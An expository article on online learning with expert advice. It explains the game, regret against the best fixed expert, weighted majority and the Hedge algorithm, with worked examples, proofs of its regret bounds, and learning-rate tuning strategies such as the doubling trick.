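# Hedge regret bounds for prediction with expert advice, and the adversaries that test them

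## The game: experts, losses, an adversary and regret

Prediction with expert advice is a problem in decision theory and game theory. In each round, a learner divides a bet among the same set of options, then sees each option's loss. It has no forecast of which option will do well and assumes nothing about where the losses come from. It aims to do not much worse overall than the best single option, which it can identify only once the game is over. *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1997) introduced Hedge, the best-known algorithm for the problem.

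Freund and Schapire introduce the problem with a gambler. Tired of losing on horses and envious of friends who win, he lets the friends bet for him. He stakes the same sum on every race and decides before each one how to divide it among them. He would give it all to the friend who will have the best season, but he doesn't know who that is. He therefore adjusts the shares as results come in, hoping to win nearly as much over the season as he would have by betting everything with the luckiest friend.

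### The rules

The formal game replaces the friends with N experts and the season with T rounds. An expert can be a weather forecaster, a computer program, a stock, or a fixed course of action, such as always playing rock in rock, paper, scissors. Each round goes as follows.

1. The learner chooses a bet p, which is a list of N shares, none of them negative, that add up to 1.
2. The adversary assigns each expert i a loss ℓᵢ between 0 and 1.
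3. The learner sees all N losses and suffers the mixture loss p · ℓ = Σᵢ pᵢℓᵢ, the average of the experts' losses weighted by the bet.

The range from 0 to 1 is a convention, since one can rescale any bounded loss to fit it. In rock, paper, scissors, a lost round has a loss of 1, a tie ½ and a win 0. The third step matters more, because Hedge in its original form requires the loss of every option. It does not apply to the harder "bandit" version of the game, in which the learner sees only the loss of the option it picked.

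The adversary is whatever sets the losses, which may be a rival or an indifferent process such as the weather. A guarantee for this game has to hold for every possible list of losses, so the learner can assume that an opponent picks the worst one. Freund and Schapire also let this opponent see the learner's current bet before setting the losses.

Over the whole game the learner runs up a cumulative loss L = Σₜ pₜ · ℓₜ, and expert i runs up Lᵢ, the sum of its own T losses. Regret is the difference

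R = L − minᵢ Lᵢ,

the learner's cumulative loss minus that of the best single expert in hindsight. Freund and Schapire call it net loss.

Take two experts, A and B, and three rounds. The learner starts with an even split. A does as badly as possible in the first round, so the learner moves part of its bet and now has three quarters on B. Then B does as badly as possible, and with the two experts level the learner goes back to an even split. (Hedge makes exactly these bets when its one setting, β, equals 1/3.)

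| Round | Bet on A | Bet on B | Loss of A | Loss of B | Mixture loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Total | | | 2 | 1.2 | 1.85 |

B is the better expert, with a cumulative loss of 1.2, so the learner's regret is 1.85 − 1.2 = 0.65. Regret can also be negative. A learner that happened to put all its weight on B, then A, then B again would have lost 0.2 in total, for a regret of 0.2 − 1.2 = −1.

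### Why the yardstick is one fixed expert

Cumulative loss alone is a poor measure of how well the learner plays. An adversary can give every expert a loss of 1 in every round, so that every learner has a cumulative loss of T after T rounds. *How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1997) makes the same point about guessing a sequence of bits. No method beats random guessing in the worst case, so a worst-case count of errors cannot separate good methods from bad ones.

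Comparing the learner with the best choice in each round, which would have lost 0.2 in the example, asks too much. Blum and Mansour, in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, prove that no learner can come near it. In each round, the adversary looks at the bet, then gives a loss of 0 to the expert with the smallest share and a loss of 1 to every other expert. The smallest of N shares is at most 1/N, so the learner loses at least 1 − 1/N per round and at least T(1 − 1/N) over T rounds. Choosing the expert with zero loss every time would have lost nothing. With ten experts and 100 rounds, the learner loses at least 90.

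The same scheme does much less damage when the learner is compared with a single expert. The adversary spares only one expert in each round, so an expert ends with a low total loss only if the adversary spares it repeatedly. But the adversary spares the expert with the smallest share of the learner's bet, and a learner that moves its bet toward experts with low losses soon gives the spared expert a larger share. The adversary then has to spare a different expert, so the individual experts accumulate losses too.

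Treating every possible sequence of choices as an expert also shows the difference. There are Nᵀ such sequences. Freund and Schapire's guarantee for N experts keeps regret below √(2T ln N) + ln N. With Nᵀ in place of N, the first term alone becomes T√(2 ln N), which exceeds T, the most any learner can lose. The guarantee is therefore uninformative when the learner is compared with a sequence that can switch experts every round. When the learner is compared with a fixed expert, the bound on average regret per round shrinks toward zero as T grows.

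Blum and Mansour also give a more practical reason for the choice. They imagine selling a decision program to a client who later complains that some simple policy would have had a lower loss. Always picking the same option is one of the simplest policies.

### Why the bet has to be spread

Suppose a learner follows one expert in each round and chooses that expert by a deterministic rule. Blum and Mansour show that every such rule fails against an adversary that knows it. The adversary can work out the learner's pick before each round, then give that expert a loss of 1 and every other expert a loss of 0. After T rounds the learner has lost T. The losses of the N experts also sum to T, so at least one expert has lost no more than T/N. With ten experts and 100 rounds, the learner loses 100 and the best expert at most 10, and doubling the number of rounds doubles this guaranteed gap.

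A natural rule of this kind is "follow the leader", which always picks the expert with the lowest cumulative loss so far. Suppose there are two experts, A and B, and ties go to A. In round 1 the experts are tied, so the learner picks A, and the adversary gives A a loss of 1 and B a loss of 0. B now leads, so the learner picks B, and the adversary gives B a loss of 1 and A a loss of 0. The experts are tied again, and the cycle repeats. After 100 rounds the learner has lost 100 and each expert has lost 50. This adversary exploits two weaknesses of follow the leader that Fotakis lists in *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization*. The rule's choice is deterministic given the past, and it can change from one round to the next.

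Follow the leader has a weak guarantee. When all losses are 0 or 1, Blum and Mansour, who call it the greedy algorithm, prove that its total loss is at most N times the best expert's, plus N − 1. Each time the learner loses, at least one expert drops out of the tie for the lowest total loss, so the learner can lose at most N times before that lowest total rises. A factor of N is about the best possible for a learner that picks one expert each round by a deterministic rule.

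Splitting the stake evenly among the tied leaders helps, but not enough. Against the same alternating penalties, this learner loses ½ in each odd round, when the experts are level, and 1 in each even round, when it has everything on the sole leader. Over 100 rounds it loses 75 while each expert loses 50, and the gap still grows in proportion to T because an expert one unit behind the leader gets no share. A fixed even split among all the experts also fails. If one expert never loses and the others always lose 1, the learner loses T(1 − 1/N) while the best expert loses nothing. The learner has to spread its stake and keep adjusting it, and an expert's share should shrink gradually as it falls behind.

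Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, built a rule that does this, for a version of the game in which each expert predicts yes or no and the learner must do the same. Every expert starts with a weight of 1. The learner adds up the weights on each side and goes with the heavier one. After a mistake it multiplies the weight of every expert that was wrong by a factor β between 0 and 1. Whenever the learner errs, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side, so the total falls to at most (1 + β)/2 of its previous value. Meanwhile an expert that has made m mistakes still holds a weight of at least βᵐ. Together these facts limit the learner to at most

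(ln N + m ln(1/β)) / ln(2/(1 + β))

mistakes. For β = ½ this comes to about 2.41(m + log₂ N). Moving β toward 1 brings the factor on m down toward 2, at the price of a larger multiple of ln N, but never below 2.

A deterministic learner cannot guarantee fewer than twice the best expert's mistakes, because the adversary can predict its choices. Suppose one expert always says yes and another always says no. The adversary can make the learner wrong in every round, while one of the two experts is wrong in at most half of them. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice* (2023) gives matching rates for general classes of predictors. If the best predictor in the class makes k mistakes, the optimal mistake bound is about 2k for a deterministic learner and about k for a randomised one, plus lower-order terms that depend on how rich the class is.

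Littlestone and Warmuth found two ways to avoid the factor of 2. In the first, the learner predicts the weighted average of the experts' predictions, a number between 0 and 1, and its loss is the distance from the truth. In the second, the learner still answers yes or no, but says yes with a probability equal to that average. Both versions have the same bound, (ln N + m ln(1/β)) / (1 − β), in which the factor on m approaches 1 as β approaches 1.

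### Betting a mixture and drawing one expert

The gambler can split his money, but a driver choosing between routes to work must take just one. A learner that must pick one expert treats its shares as probabilities and draws expert i with probability pᵢ. Its expected loss is Σᵢ pᵢℓᵢ, which equals the mixture loss. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues interpret weather forecasts this way. If the day stays dry, a forecast of 0.7 for rain has a loss of 0.7, which is the chance of error for someone who randomly announces rain with probability 0.7.

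Any bound on the cumulative mixture loss is therefore also a bound on the expected loss of a learner that draws an expert at random. The actual loss in a single game depends on the draws, so a bound that holds in nearly every game has to be somewhat larger. *Experts with Lower-Bounded Loss Feedback* (Gofer and Gilboa, 2020) sets up the game with random draws and gives the usual form of the correction. Hedge's expected regret is at most of order √(T ln N), and with probability at least 1 − δ its actual regret is at most of order √(T ln(N/δ)). For ten experts and a 1% chance of failure, N/δ is 1,000, whose logarithm is three times that of 10, so the bound grows by a factor of about 1.7, constants aside. Littlestone and Warmuth give a similar result for the number of mistakes. If the expected number is at most b, the probability of more than (1 + a)b mistakes is at most e^(−a²b/3), for any a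 between 0 and 1. With b = 300 and a = 0.2, the learner has less than a 2% chance of making more than 360 mistakes.

Drawing at random protects the learner only if the adversary sets the round's losses before it sees the draw. Otherwise the adversary can penalise the drawn expert every time, and the learner can again lose all T rounds. Littlestone and Warmuth's bound on expected mistakes allows the outcomes to depend on the learner's earlier predictions, provided the new prediction keeps its stated probability given the present outcome. Their high-probability bound also requires each prediction to keep that probability given the learner's earlier predictions and the whole sequence of outcomes, including future ones. A learner may therefore draw one random number at the start and reuse it in every round without changing its expected number of mistakes, so long as the outcomes do not depend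 on that number. But the high-probability bound then no longer applies, and one unlucky draw can cause mistakes throughout the game.

An oblivious adversary fixes all the losses before the game begins, while an adaptive adversary sets them during play and may react to what the learner has done. The two are equally strong against a learner that bets a mixture by a fixed rule. Each bet follows from the past losses, so an adversary that knows the rule can calculate the entire game in advance. Freund and Schapire can therefore let the losses depend on the current bet without weakening their result. The difference matters against a learner that draws an expert at random, because an oblivious adversary cannot know the draws in advance. Gofer and Gilboa add that regret has a clearer meaning against an oblivious adversary, since an adaptive one might have set different losses had the learner stayed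 with one expert throughout.

### Does randomness itself help?

With β = ½, the weighted majority bound drops from 2.41(m + log₂ N) to about 1.39(m + log₂ N) when the learner randomises. In the blog post *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, Yudkowsky (2008) disputed that this shows a learner predicts better by tossing coins. The experts' weights evolve in the same way whatever the learner predicts, so the coin tosses add no information. On his account, the improvement comes from assuming that the adversary can't see the random bits, and the better bound fails if it can. A lower upper bound also doesn't show that one algorithm beats another, because either may do far better in practice than anyone has proved.

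Yudkowsky also predicted from this argument that the deterministic rule should do better on ordinary problems, where no adversary anticipates the learner's choices, provided that some experts are right more than half the time. This is plausible, because if three quarters of the weight is on yes and the weights are at all informative, always saying yes is better than saying yes with probability three quarters. One commenter simulated experts with independent errors and found that the randomised rule did worse on average.

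Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, replied in the comments and granted much of this. If the inputs follow a fixed probability distribution, randomness never helps, because an average over deterministic strategies cannot beat the best of them. But randomness can help in the worst case, and Aaronson gave an example. Exactly a quarter of n bits are 1s, all in the left half or all in the right half, and the task is to say which half. A deterministic procedure must look at n/4 + 1 bits in the worst case. A procedure that looks at random positions finds a 1 with probability 1/4 each time, so it needs about four looks on average, regardless of the string's length or who chose it.

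Yudkowsky did not dispute the mathematics but wanted to replace "worst case" with a franker phrase about an adversarial superintelligence that can read everything in the learner's mind except its random bits. Aaronson accepted the description and called theoretical computer science "mathematicized paranoia", but said that theorists use worst-case analysis because algorithm designers do not presume to know what inputs will arrive. This is the main disagreement in the later comments on Yudkowsky's *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*. Yudkowsky argued that once you know your probability distribution, you should optimise for it and forget the worst case. Aaronson called that "an enormous 'once'", since a programmer normally has only a vague idea of a typical input.

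Aaronson and Yudkowsky are both right about the mathematics, but they disagree about whether a learner should commit to a distribution. Hedge is on Aaronson's side, since its guarantee assumes no distribution. But the betting game does not depend on hidden random draws. Littlestone and Warmuth's averaging version uses no randomness and has the same bound as the randomized version, and Freund and Schapire's adversary sees the bet before it acts. The learner defeats the adversary by splitting its stake. A learner that has to pick one option uses random draws instead of splitting, and Yudkowsky's objection applies in full to that learner, because its guarantee fails against anyone who can predict the draws.

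### Origins

The basic ideas go back to the 1950s. In *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006), Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi credit David Blackwell, James Hannan (whose paper dates from 1957) and Herbert Robbins, who studied long runs of similar decisions and already used randomisation to keep regret small. Computer scientists took up the problem in the late 1980s. Littlestone and Warmuth first presented weighted majority in 1989, and Vladimir Vovk described a related algorithm in 1990. This early work showed that the ratio of the learner's loss to the best expert's can approach 1. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, including Freund, Schapire and Warmuth, then studied the difference between the two losses and gave what they believed were the first precise bounds on it, for yes-or-no outcomes. Freund and Schapire presented their own version at a conference in Barcelona in March 1995 and published the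 full paper in 1997. Half of it concerns boosting, which combines many rough prediction rules into one accurate rule. For the betting game, they kept Littlestone and Warmuth's method of multiplying weights by a factor that depends on the loss, and showed that it works for any losses between 0 and 1, though with slightly weaker bounds in some special cases.

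## The Hedge algorithm and the proof of its bound

Hedge gives each expert a weight and cuts that weight whenever the expert incurs a loss. Its one parameter is a number β between 0 and 1, so Freund and Schapire call it Hedge(β). Before the first round, the learner assigns the N experts weights that sum to 1, giving each 1/N if it has no reason to favour any of them. Each round then has three steps.

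1. The learner adds up the weights to get a total W and bets the share pᵢ = wᵢ/W on expert i.
2. The adversary reveals the losses, and the learner suffers the mixture loss p · ℓ.
3. The learner multiplies each weight wᵢ by β^(ℓᵢ).

An expert with a loss of 0 keeps its whole weight, one with a loss of ½ keeps the fraction √β, and one with a loss of 1 keeps the fraction β. Multiplying powers of β adds their exponents, so whatever the order of the losses, expert i's weight at any point equals its starting weight times β^(Lᵢ), where Lᵢ is its cumulative loss so far.

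Many authors write the factor as e^(−ηℓ), with a learning rate η = ln(1/β). When β is close to 1, η is close to 0 and the split of the stake hardly changes. De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013) point out in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* that letting η grow without limit turns Hedge into follow the leader, with the stake split evenly among tied leaders. The choice of η therefore places Hedge between a fixed even split and follow the leader, and some adversary can beat each of these extremes badly.

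### Three rounds by hand

In the three-round game between experts A and B, the learner used β = 1/3. These are the weights behind its bets.

| After round | Losses of A and B | Weight of A | Weight of B | Total weight | Mixture loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 | |
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 and 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 and 0.2 | 0.056 | 0.134 | 0.189 | 0.60 |

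After round 1, A has a third of B's weight, so B gets three quarters of the next bet. After round 2, their weights are equal again. In round 3, B's small loss multiplies its weight by (1/3)^0.2, or about 0.8.

The total weight falls by a larger fraction when the learner loses more. It falls by a third in round 1, a half in round 2 and 43% in round 3. In the first two rounds, the fall is exactly 1 − β = 2/3 times the mixture loss. In round 3 that product is 40%, slightly less than the actual fall. The proof uses the fact that the fall is never smaller than this product.

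### Proof of the 1997 bound

Write L for the learner's cumulative loss and L* for the best expert's. With equal starting weights, Theorem 2 of Freund and Schapire guarantees, for every possible list of losses,

L ≤ (L* ln(1/β) + ln N) / (1 − β).

The proof finds an upper limit and a lower limit on the total weight left at the end of the game, then compares them.

**Upper limit.** For any loss r between 0 and 1, β^r ≤ 1 − (1 − β)r. The left side is a convex curve in r, the right side is the straight line joining its two ends, and a convex curve lies on or below such a line. Applying this to every expert gives the new total weight after one round:

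Σᵢ wᵢβ^(ℓᵢ) ≤ Σᵢ wᵢ(1 − (1 − β)ℓᵢ) = W(1 − (1 − β) p · ℓ).

Each round therefore removes at least the fraction (1 − β) p · ℓ of the total weight. This holds with equality when every loss is 0 or 1, as in rounds 1 and 2 above. Since 1 + x ≤ e^x for every x, each round multiplies the total by at most e^(−(1−β) p·ℓ). The total starts at 1, so after T rounds it is at most e^(−(1−β)L).

The total weight is at least as large as any single weight. The best expert's final weight is β^(L*)/N, so the final total is at least β^(L*)/N.

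The lower and upper bounds together give β^(L*)/N ≤ e^(−(1−β)L). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives (1 − β)L ≤ L* ln(1/β) + ln N, and dividing by 1 − β gives the theorem.

The proof works for whatever bet and losses occurred in each round, so the bound holds even if the adversary saw the bet before choosing the losses. For the three-round game, the theorem limits the learner's loss to 3.02, which is uninformative because nobody can lose more than 3 in three rounds. The learner actually lost 1.85. The bound becomes informative only in longer games.

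Freund and Schapire note that the bound still holds if the learner multiplies each expert's weight by any factor between β^ℓ and 1 − (1 − β)ℓ, where ℓ is that expert's loss. The proof's upper limit on the total weight requires a factor of at most 1 − (1 − β)ℓ, and its lower limit requires a factor of at least β^ℓ.

### Choosing β

The theorem has the form L ≤ cL* + a ln N, with c = ln(1/β)/(1 − β) and a = 1/(1 − β). With β = 0.5, c is 1.39 and a is 2, so the learner may lose up to 39% more than the best expert, plus only 2 ln N for having many experts. With β = 0.99, c is only 1.005, but a is 100. Freund and Schapire use earlier work by Vovk to show that no algorithm can improve on both constants at once.

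To balance the two costs, the learner needs some idea of how much the best expert will lose. Suppose it knows a cap L̃, so that L* ≤ L̃. Lemma 4 of Freund and Schapire then recommends

β = 1 / (1 + √(2 ln N / L̃)),

which leads to

L ≤ L* + √(2L̃ ln N) + ln N.

They only sketch the proof, but the algebra is short. Let s = √(2 ln N / L̃), so that 1/β = 1 + s. The inequality ln(1/β) ≤ (1 − β²)/(2β) holds for every β between 0 and 1, and dividing it by 1 − β gives c ≤ (1 + β)/(2β) = 1 + s/2. The other constant is a = 1 + 1/s. Theorem 2 therefore gives

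L ≤ L* + (s/2)L* + (ln N)/s + ln N.

Because L* ≤ L̃, the term (s/2)L* is at most √(L̃ ln N / 2). The term (ln N)/s equals √(L̃ ln N / 2), so their sum is at most √(2L̃ ln N).

A learner that knows only the number of rounds can use L̃ = T, since no expert can lose more than T. With ten experts and 1,000 rounds, this gives β ≈ 0.936 and a regret of at most about 70, or 0.07 per round.

### When the best expert loses little

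If the learner knows that the best of the ten experts will lose at most 50 over the 1,000 rounds, the recommended β drops to about 0.77 and the regret bound drops from 70 to about 17.5. The bound no longer depends on the number of rounds.

Cutting weights sharply hurts the learner only when it cuts the best expert's weight, which happens only when that expert loses. In a round where the best expert loses nothing, its share of the total weight never falls, and it rises whenever another expert loses. The overhead c − 1 in the formula therefore multiplies L*, not T. If the best expert's losses total at most 50, the learner can safely remove 23% of an expert's weight for a full loss. If they could total 1,000, the safe cut is about 6%.

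If the best expert never loses, L̃ = 0 and the formula gives β = 0. The learner then drops an expert at its first loss of any size, and its own cumulative loss is at most ln N, which is 2.3 for ten experts, however long the game lasts. If the adversary gives one remaining expert a loss of 1 each round until only one is left, the learner loses 1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/2 ≈ 1.93. But if the cap is wrong and every expert eventually loses something, all the weights reach zero and the learner can't form a distribution over the experts.

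### A sharper proof with Hoeffding's lemma

For a learner that knows only T, the 1997 bound is about twice as large as it needs to be. A better analysis gives

regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8,

and the choice η = √(8 ln N / T) turns this into √(T ln N / 2). Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families*, credit this bound to Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues. The proof below follows de Rooij and colleagues, who split the regret into two parts and limit each one.

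Let hₜ be the mixture loss in round t and Wₜ the total weight before that round, with W₁ = 1. Define

mₜ = −(1/η) ln(Wₜ₊₁/Wₜ),

which measures how far the total weight falls in round t, on a scale that allows comparison with a loss. Adding and subtracting the sum of the mₜ gives

regret = (Σₜ mₜ − L*) + Σₜ (hₜ − mₜ).

**The first part** is at most (ln N)/η. In the sum of the mₜ, the intermediate weights cancel, leaving −(1/η) ln of the final total weight. That total is at least e^(−ηL*)/N, by the same lower bound as before, so Σₜ mₜ ≤ L* + (ln N)/η.

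**The second part** is at most η/8 per round. The ratio Wₜ₊₁/Wₜ equals Σᵢ pᵢe^(−ηℓᵢ), which is the average of e^(−ηX) when X is the loss of an expert drawn with the probabilities in the bet. Hoeffding's lemma says that for any random X between 0 and 1 with mean h,

ln E[e^(−ηX)] ≤ −ηh + η²/8.

Dividing by −η gives mₜ ≥ hₜ − η/8, as required.

The proof of the lemma treats ln E[e^(−ηX)] as a function of η. At η = 0 its value is 0 and its slope is −h. Its second derivative is the variance of X under probabilities reweighted in proportion to e^(−ηX). This variance is at most ¼ because X lies between 0 and 1, and it equals ¼ when X is 0 half the time and 1 half the time under those probabilities. The function therefore cannot exceed −ηh + ½ · ¼ · η².

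A larger η lowers (ln N)/η and raises ηT/8, and the sum is smallest when the two terms are equal. With ten experts and 1,000 rounds, this happens at η ≈ 0.136 (β ≈ 0.873). Each term is then about 17, and regret is at most about 34.

| What the learner knows (N = 10, T = 1,000) | Bound | β | Regret at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| T only | 1997 form | 0.936 | 70.2 |
| T only | Hoeffding form | 0.873 | 33.9 |
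| The best expert loses at most 50 | 1997 form | 0.767 | 17.5 |
| The best expert loses nothing | 1997 form | 0 | 2.3 |

Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives a proof that shows where the factor of two comes from. It replaces e^x with 1 + x + x²/2, which is a valid upper bound when x is not positive, and obtains (ln N)/η + ηT/2. The best η gives √(2T ln N), or 68 in the example. This proof bounds the regret using the square of each loss, which can be as large as 1, while Hoeffding's lemma uses the variance of the losses, which is at most ¼. Halving the bound therefore only requires doubling the algorithm's learning rate.

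The variance also connects the two forms of the guarantee. For small η, the difference hₜ − mₜ is roughly η/2 times the variance of the experts' losses under the bet, and that variance is at most hₜ(1 − hₜ). Since this product is at most ¼, the difference is at most about η/8 per round, which gives the bound in terms of T. The product is also at most hₜ, so the difference is at most about ηhₜ/2, which gives a bound that is small when the losses are small.

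Both guarantees hold for the same run of the algorithm. Suppose a learner sets β = 0.767, expecting the best expert to lose at most 50, but the best expert loses 400. The Hoeffding form still limits the learner's regret to 42, only 8 more than the guarantee of 34 from tuning for T alone. A correct guess would have halved the guarantee of 34.

### The cost of starting ignorant and the cost of reacting

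The term (ln N)/η accounts for the learner not knowing at the start which expert is best. The learner begins with only 1/N of its weight on that expert and incurs losses while the other weights shrink. Suppose one of ten experts never loses and the other nine lose 1 in every round. With η = 0.136, the learner loses 0.9 in the first round and about 17.4 over the whole game, almost all of it in the first few dozen rounds. This is close to (ln 10)/η ≈ 17.0, and the small remainder falls under the bound's other term. A larger η would shift weight to the good expert sooner.

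The term ηT/8 accounts for the extra loss the learner can incur by responding to losses that don't predict later ones. This extra loss is largest when half the stake is on experts that lose 1 and half on experts that lose 0, since the variance of the losses is then ¼. If the two halves swap losses in the next round, the learner has just moved some of its stake towards the half that now loses 1. Over the two rounds each expert loses 1, and the learner loses ½ + 1/(1 + e^(−η)), which is about 1 + η/4. With a smaller η, the learner would have moved less of its stake and lost less.

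An adversary can exploit either weakness, but neither alone accounts for the whole bound. Gravin and colleagues combine them in one game, where Hedge incurs almost the full regret from both.

With a fixed learning rate η, Hedge never has negative regret, though some other learners do on lucky sequences. Its regret is the sum of Σₜ(hₜ − mₜ) and Σₜ mₜ − L*. The first term is nonnegative because mₜ never exceeds hₜ. The second is nonnegative because the final total weight is at most e^(−ηL*), so Σₜ mₜ is at least L*.

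### Bounded losses

Both proofs need losses between 0 and 1, because the straight-line inequality fails for larger losses and Hoeffding's lemma needs a known range. For losses between 0 and B, rescaling gives a regret bound of B√(T ln N / 2). Without rescaling, each round adds ηB²/8 to the bound. *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (2012) derives the bound in this form.

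A regret bound requires some limit on the size of the losses. Suppose the learner splits its stake evenly between two experts in the first round, and the adversary gives one a loss of B and the other a loss of 0, then gives both a loss of 0 in every later round. The learner's regret is B/2, so without a limit on B the adversary can make it arbitrarily large.

The limit need not be the same for every expert, however. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2015) proves that

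regret ≤ (ln N)/η + η Σₜ Σᵢ pᵢℓᵢ²

provided only that no loss is below −1/η. A loss can be very large without much damage if the expert that suffers it holds a tiny share of the bet.

A learner can also use a higher learning rate when its options differ little in payoff. Di Gregorio, Fusco and colleagues (2026) use this in *Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade against a Smooth Adversary* to help a broker choose among pricing rules for trades between a buyer and a seller. They arrange many copies of Hedge in a tree, where each level refines the choice made above it. With each level down, their upper bound on the logarithm of the number of options doubles, and their upper bound on the expected difference in profit halves. They also double the learning rate, which keeps both terms of the regret bound of order √T at every level.

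### Losses the learner cannot see

In the bandit version of the game, the learner sees only one loss per round, so it can't carry out step 3. The standard fix, which Seldin presents as EXP3, is to estimate the missing losses. The learner divides the loss it saw by the probability of having drawn that option and enters 0 for all the others. These estimates are correct on average, but they can be as large as 1/pᵢ, so Hoeffding's lemma no longer gives a useful limit. The cruder argument with squared losses still works, because the expected value of Σᵢ pᵢ × (estimate)² is at most N. The ηT/2 term in the bound therefore becomes ηNT/2, and the bound becomes √(2NT ln N). With ten options and 1,000 rounds, this is about 215, compared with 68 when the learner sees every loss.

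Hedge's regret can still be bounded when losses are missing because some experts were inactive. *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* combines forecasts from specialists that are active only some of the time. The learner bets only on the active experts and leaves the others' weights unchanged. If losses lie between 0 and 1, its regret against any one expert, counted over the rounds in which that expert was active, is at most (ln N)/η plus η/8 for each such round.

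### A known number of rounds

For a fixed η, the guarantee holds after every round, so the learner needs to know T only to choose η well. Suppose it sets η = 0.136, which is tuned for 1,000 rounds. If the game stops after 100, the bound on its regret is 19, while an η tuned for 100 rounds would have given 11. If the game lasts 10,000 rounds, the bound is 187, against 107 for an η tuned to that length. With a fixed η, the reaction term grows in proportion to T, so a learner that doesn't know when the game will end has to lower η during the game.

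### Starting weights

Equal starting weights enter the proof only through the lower limit, where the best expert's final weight is β^(L*)/N. If expert i starts with weight wᵢ instead of 1/N, the same argument gives

L ≤ (Lᵢ ln(1/β) + ln(1/wᵢ)) / (1 − β)

for every expert i at once. In the Hoeffding form, regret against expert i is at most ln(1/wᵢ)/η + ηT/8. Freund and Schapire describe the starting weights as a "prior", a statement of which experts the learner expects to do well. The comparison with Bayesian statistics is exact in one case. de Rooij and colleagues note that if η = 1 and each loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that an expert gave to what happened, Hedge's shares are the Bayesian posterior probabilities.

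A prior that favours the best expert lowers the regret bound, and one that favours another expert raises it by less than one might expect. Suppose the learner has ten experts and gives its favourite a starting weight of ½ and each of the others 1/18. With η = 0.136, the term ln(1/w)/η in the bound, where w is the best expert's starting weight, is 5.1 if the favourite turns out best and 21.3 if another expert does, compared with 17.0 under equal weights. If an expert's starting weight is zero, it stays at zero, and the learner has no regret guarantee against that expert.

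Unequal starting weights also allow an infinite list of experts, where equal weights are impossible. If expert number i starts with weight 1/(i(i + 1)), the weights sum to 1, and the logarithm of the inverse weight is only about 13.8 for the thousandth expert.

The learner may also have many good experts. Let S be any set of experts whose starting weights add up to w. Their combined final weight is at least w times β raised to the largest cumulative loss in S, and Freund and Schapire use this as the lower limit instead of the weight of a single expert. The result is

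L ≤ (max over S of Lᵢ × ln(1/β) + ln(1/w)) / (1 − β).

With equal starting weights and a share ε of all experts in S, ln(1/ε) replaces ln N. For a million experts and 1,000 rounds, the Hoeffding form with the best η guarantees a regret of at most 83 against the single best expert and at most 48 against the worst expert in the top 1%. The second figure would be the same with a billion experts. *Online Learning* (2019) calls the second comparison ε-quantile regret. *Minimax Optimal Quantile and Semi-Adversarial Regret via Root-Logarithmic Regularizers* (2021) proves that the best possible growth rate for ε-quantile regret is √(T ln(1/ε)), so Hedge achieves the best rate when the learner knows ε and tunes η for it.

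The small-loss effect also carries over. If 1% of the experts never lose, a learner with β = 0 loses at most ln 100 ≈ 4.6 in total. *Prediction with Advice of Unknown Number of Experts* (2010) makes the same point about the related Aggregating Algorithm, whose bound is much better than the square-root bounds when a share ε of the experts is close to perfect.

One inequality from de Rooij and colleagues covers both the prior and the set of good experts. Let q be any fixed probability distribution over the experts, chosen in hindsight. The learner's loss exceeds the loss of q by at most D(q‖w)/η + ηT/8, where D(q‖w) = Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/wᵢ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q lies from the starting weights w. Putting all of q on expert i gives D = ln(1/wᵢ). If the starting weights are equal, spreading q evenly over the best share ε of experts gives D = ln(1/ε). The second case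 improves slightly on the bound for the set S, because it compares the learner with the average loss of the good experts, which is at most the loss of the worst of them.

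## Setting the learning rate without knowing the future

With ten experts, the best fixed learning rate is 0.136 for a game of 1,000 rounds and 0.043 for a game of 10,000. A learner that knows neither the length of the game nor how much the best expert will lose can guess a length and start again if the game runs longer, or it can lower the rate a little in every round.

### Restarting with a doubled horizon

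The doubling trick splits the game into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. At the start of each block, the learner resets all weights to be equal and picks η as if the game would end with that block. Regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the regrets in the blocks, because the best expert within a block loses no more there than the best expert overall. Each block's regret bound is √2 times the previous one, so the last few blocks account for most of the sum. In a long game, the total is between 2.4 and 2.9 times the bound for a known horizon. For ten experts and 1,000 rounds, the total is about 80, compared with 34 for a known horizon.

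The doubling trick also works for other quantities that can only grow. As de Rooij and colleagues describe, the learner sets a budget for a quantity such as the best expert's loss, and restarts with twice the budget when the quantity exceeds it.

Besides giving a larger constant, the doubling trick makes the learner discard everything it has learned at each restart. Suppose again that one of ten experts never loses and the other nine lose 1 in every round. A learner that knows T = 1,000 loses about 17 in total. A learner that uses the doubling trick instead loses about 45, because it has to find the good expert from scratch ten times.

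### A rate that falls in every round

The learner can instead set ηₜ = 2√(ln N / t) in round t and give expert i a weight of e^(−ηₜLᵢ), where Lᵢ is the expert's cumulative loss so far. Because ηₜ changes every round, the learner has to recompute every weight from these losses instead of multiplying the old weights by a new factor.

For any sequence of rates that never rises, Hedge satisfies

regret ≤ (ln N)/η_T + (1/8) Σₜ ηₜ.

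The proof follows the Hoeffding argument, but computes mₜ at the current rate: mₜ = −(1/ηₜ) ln Σᵢ pᵢe^(−ηₜℓᵢ). De Rooij and colleagues call this the mix loss. In each round, the mixture loss still exceeds the mix loss by at most ηₜ/8. The new step is to bound the sum of the mix losses. When every round uses the same rate, lowering that rate never decreases the sum. Each time the rate drops, recomputing the earlier rounds at the lower rate can therefore only raise their total. So the actual sum is at most the sum obtained by using the final rate η_T from the start, which is at most L* + (ln N)/η_T.

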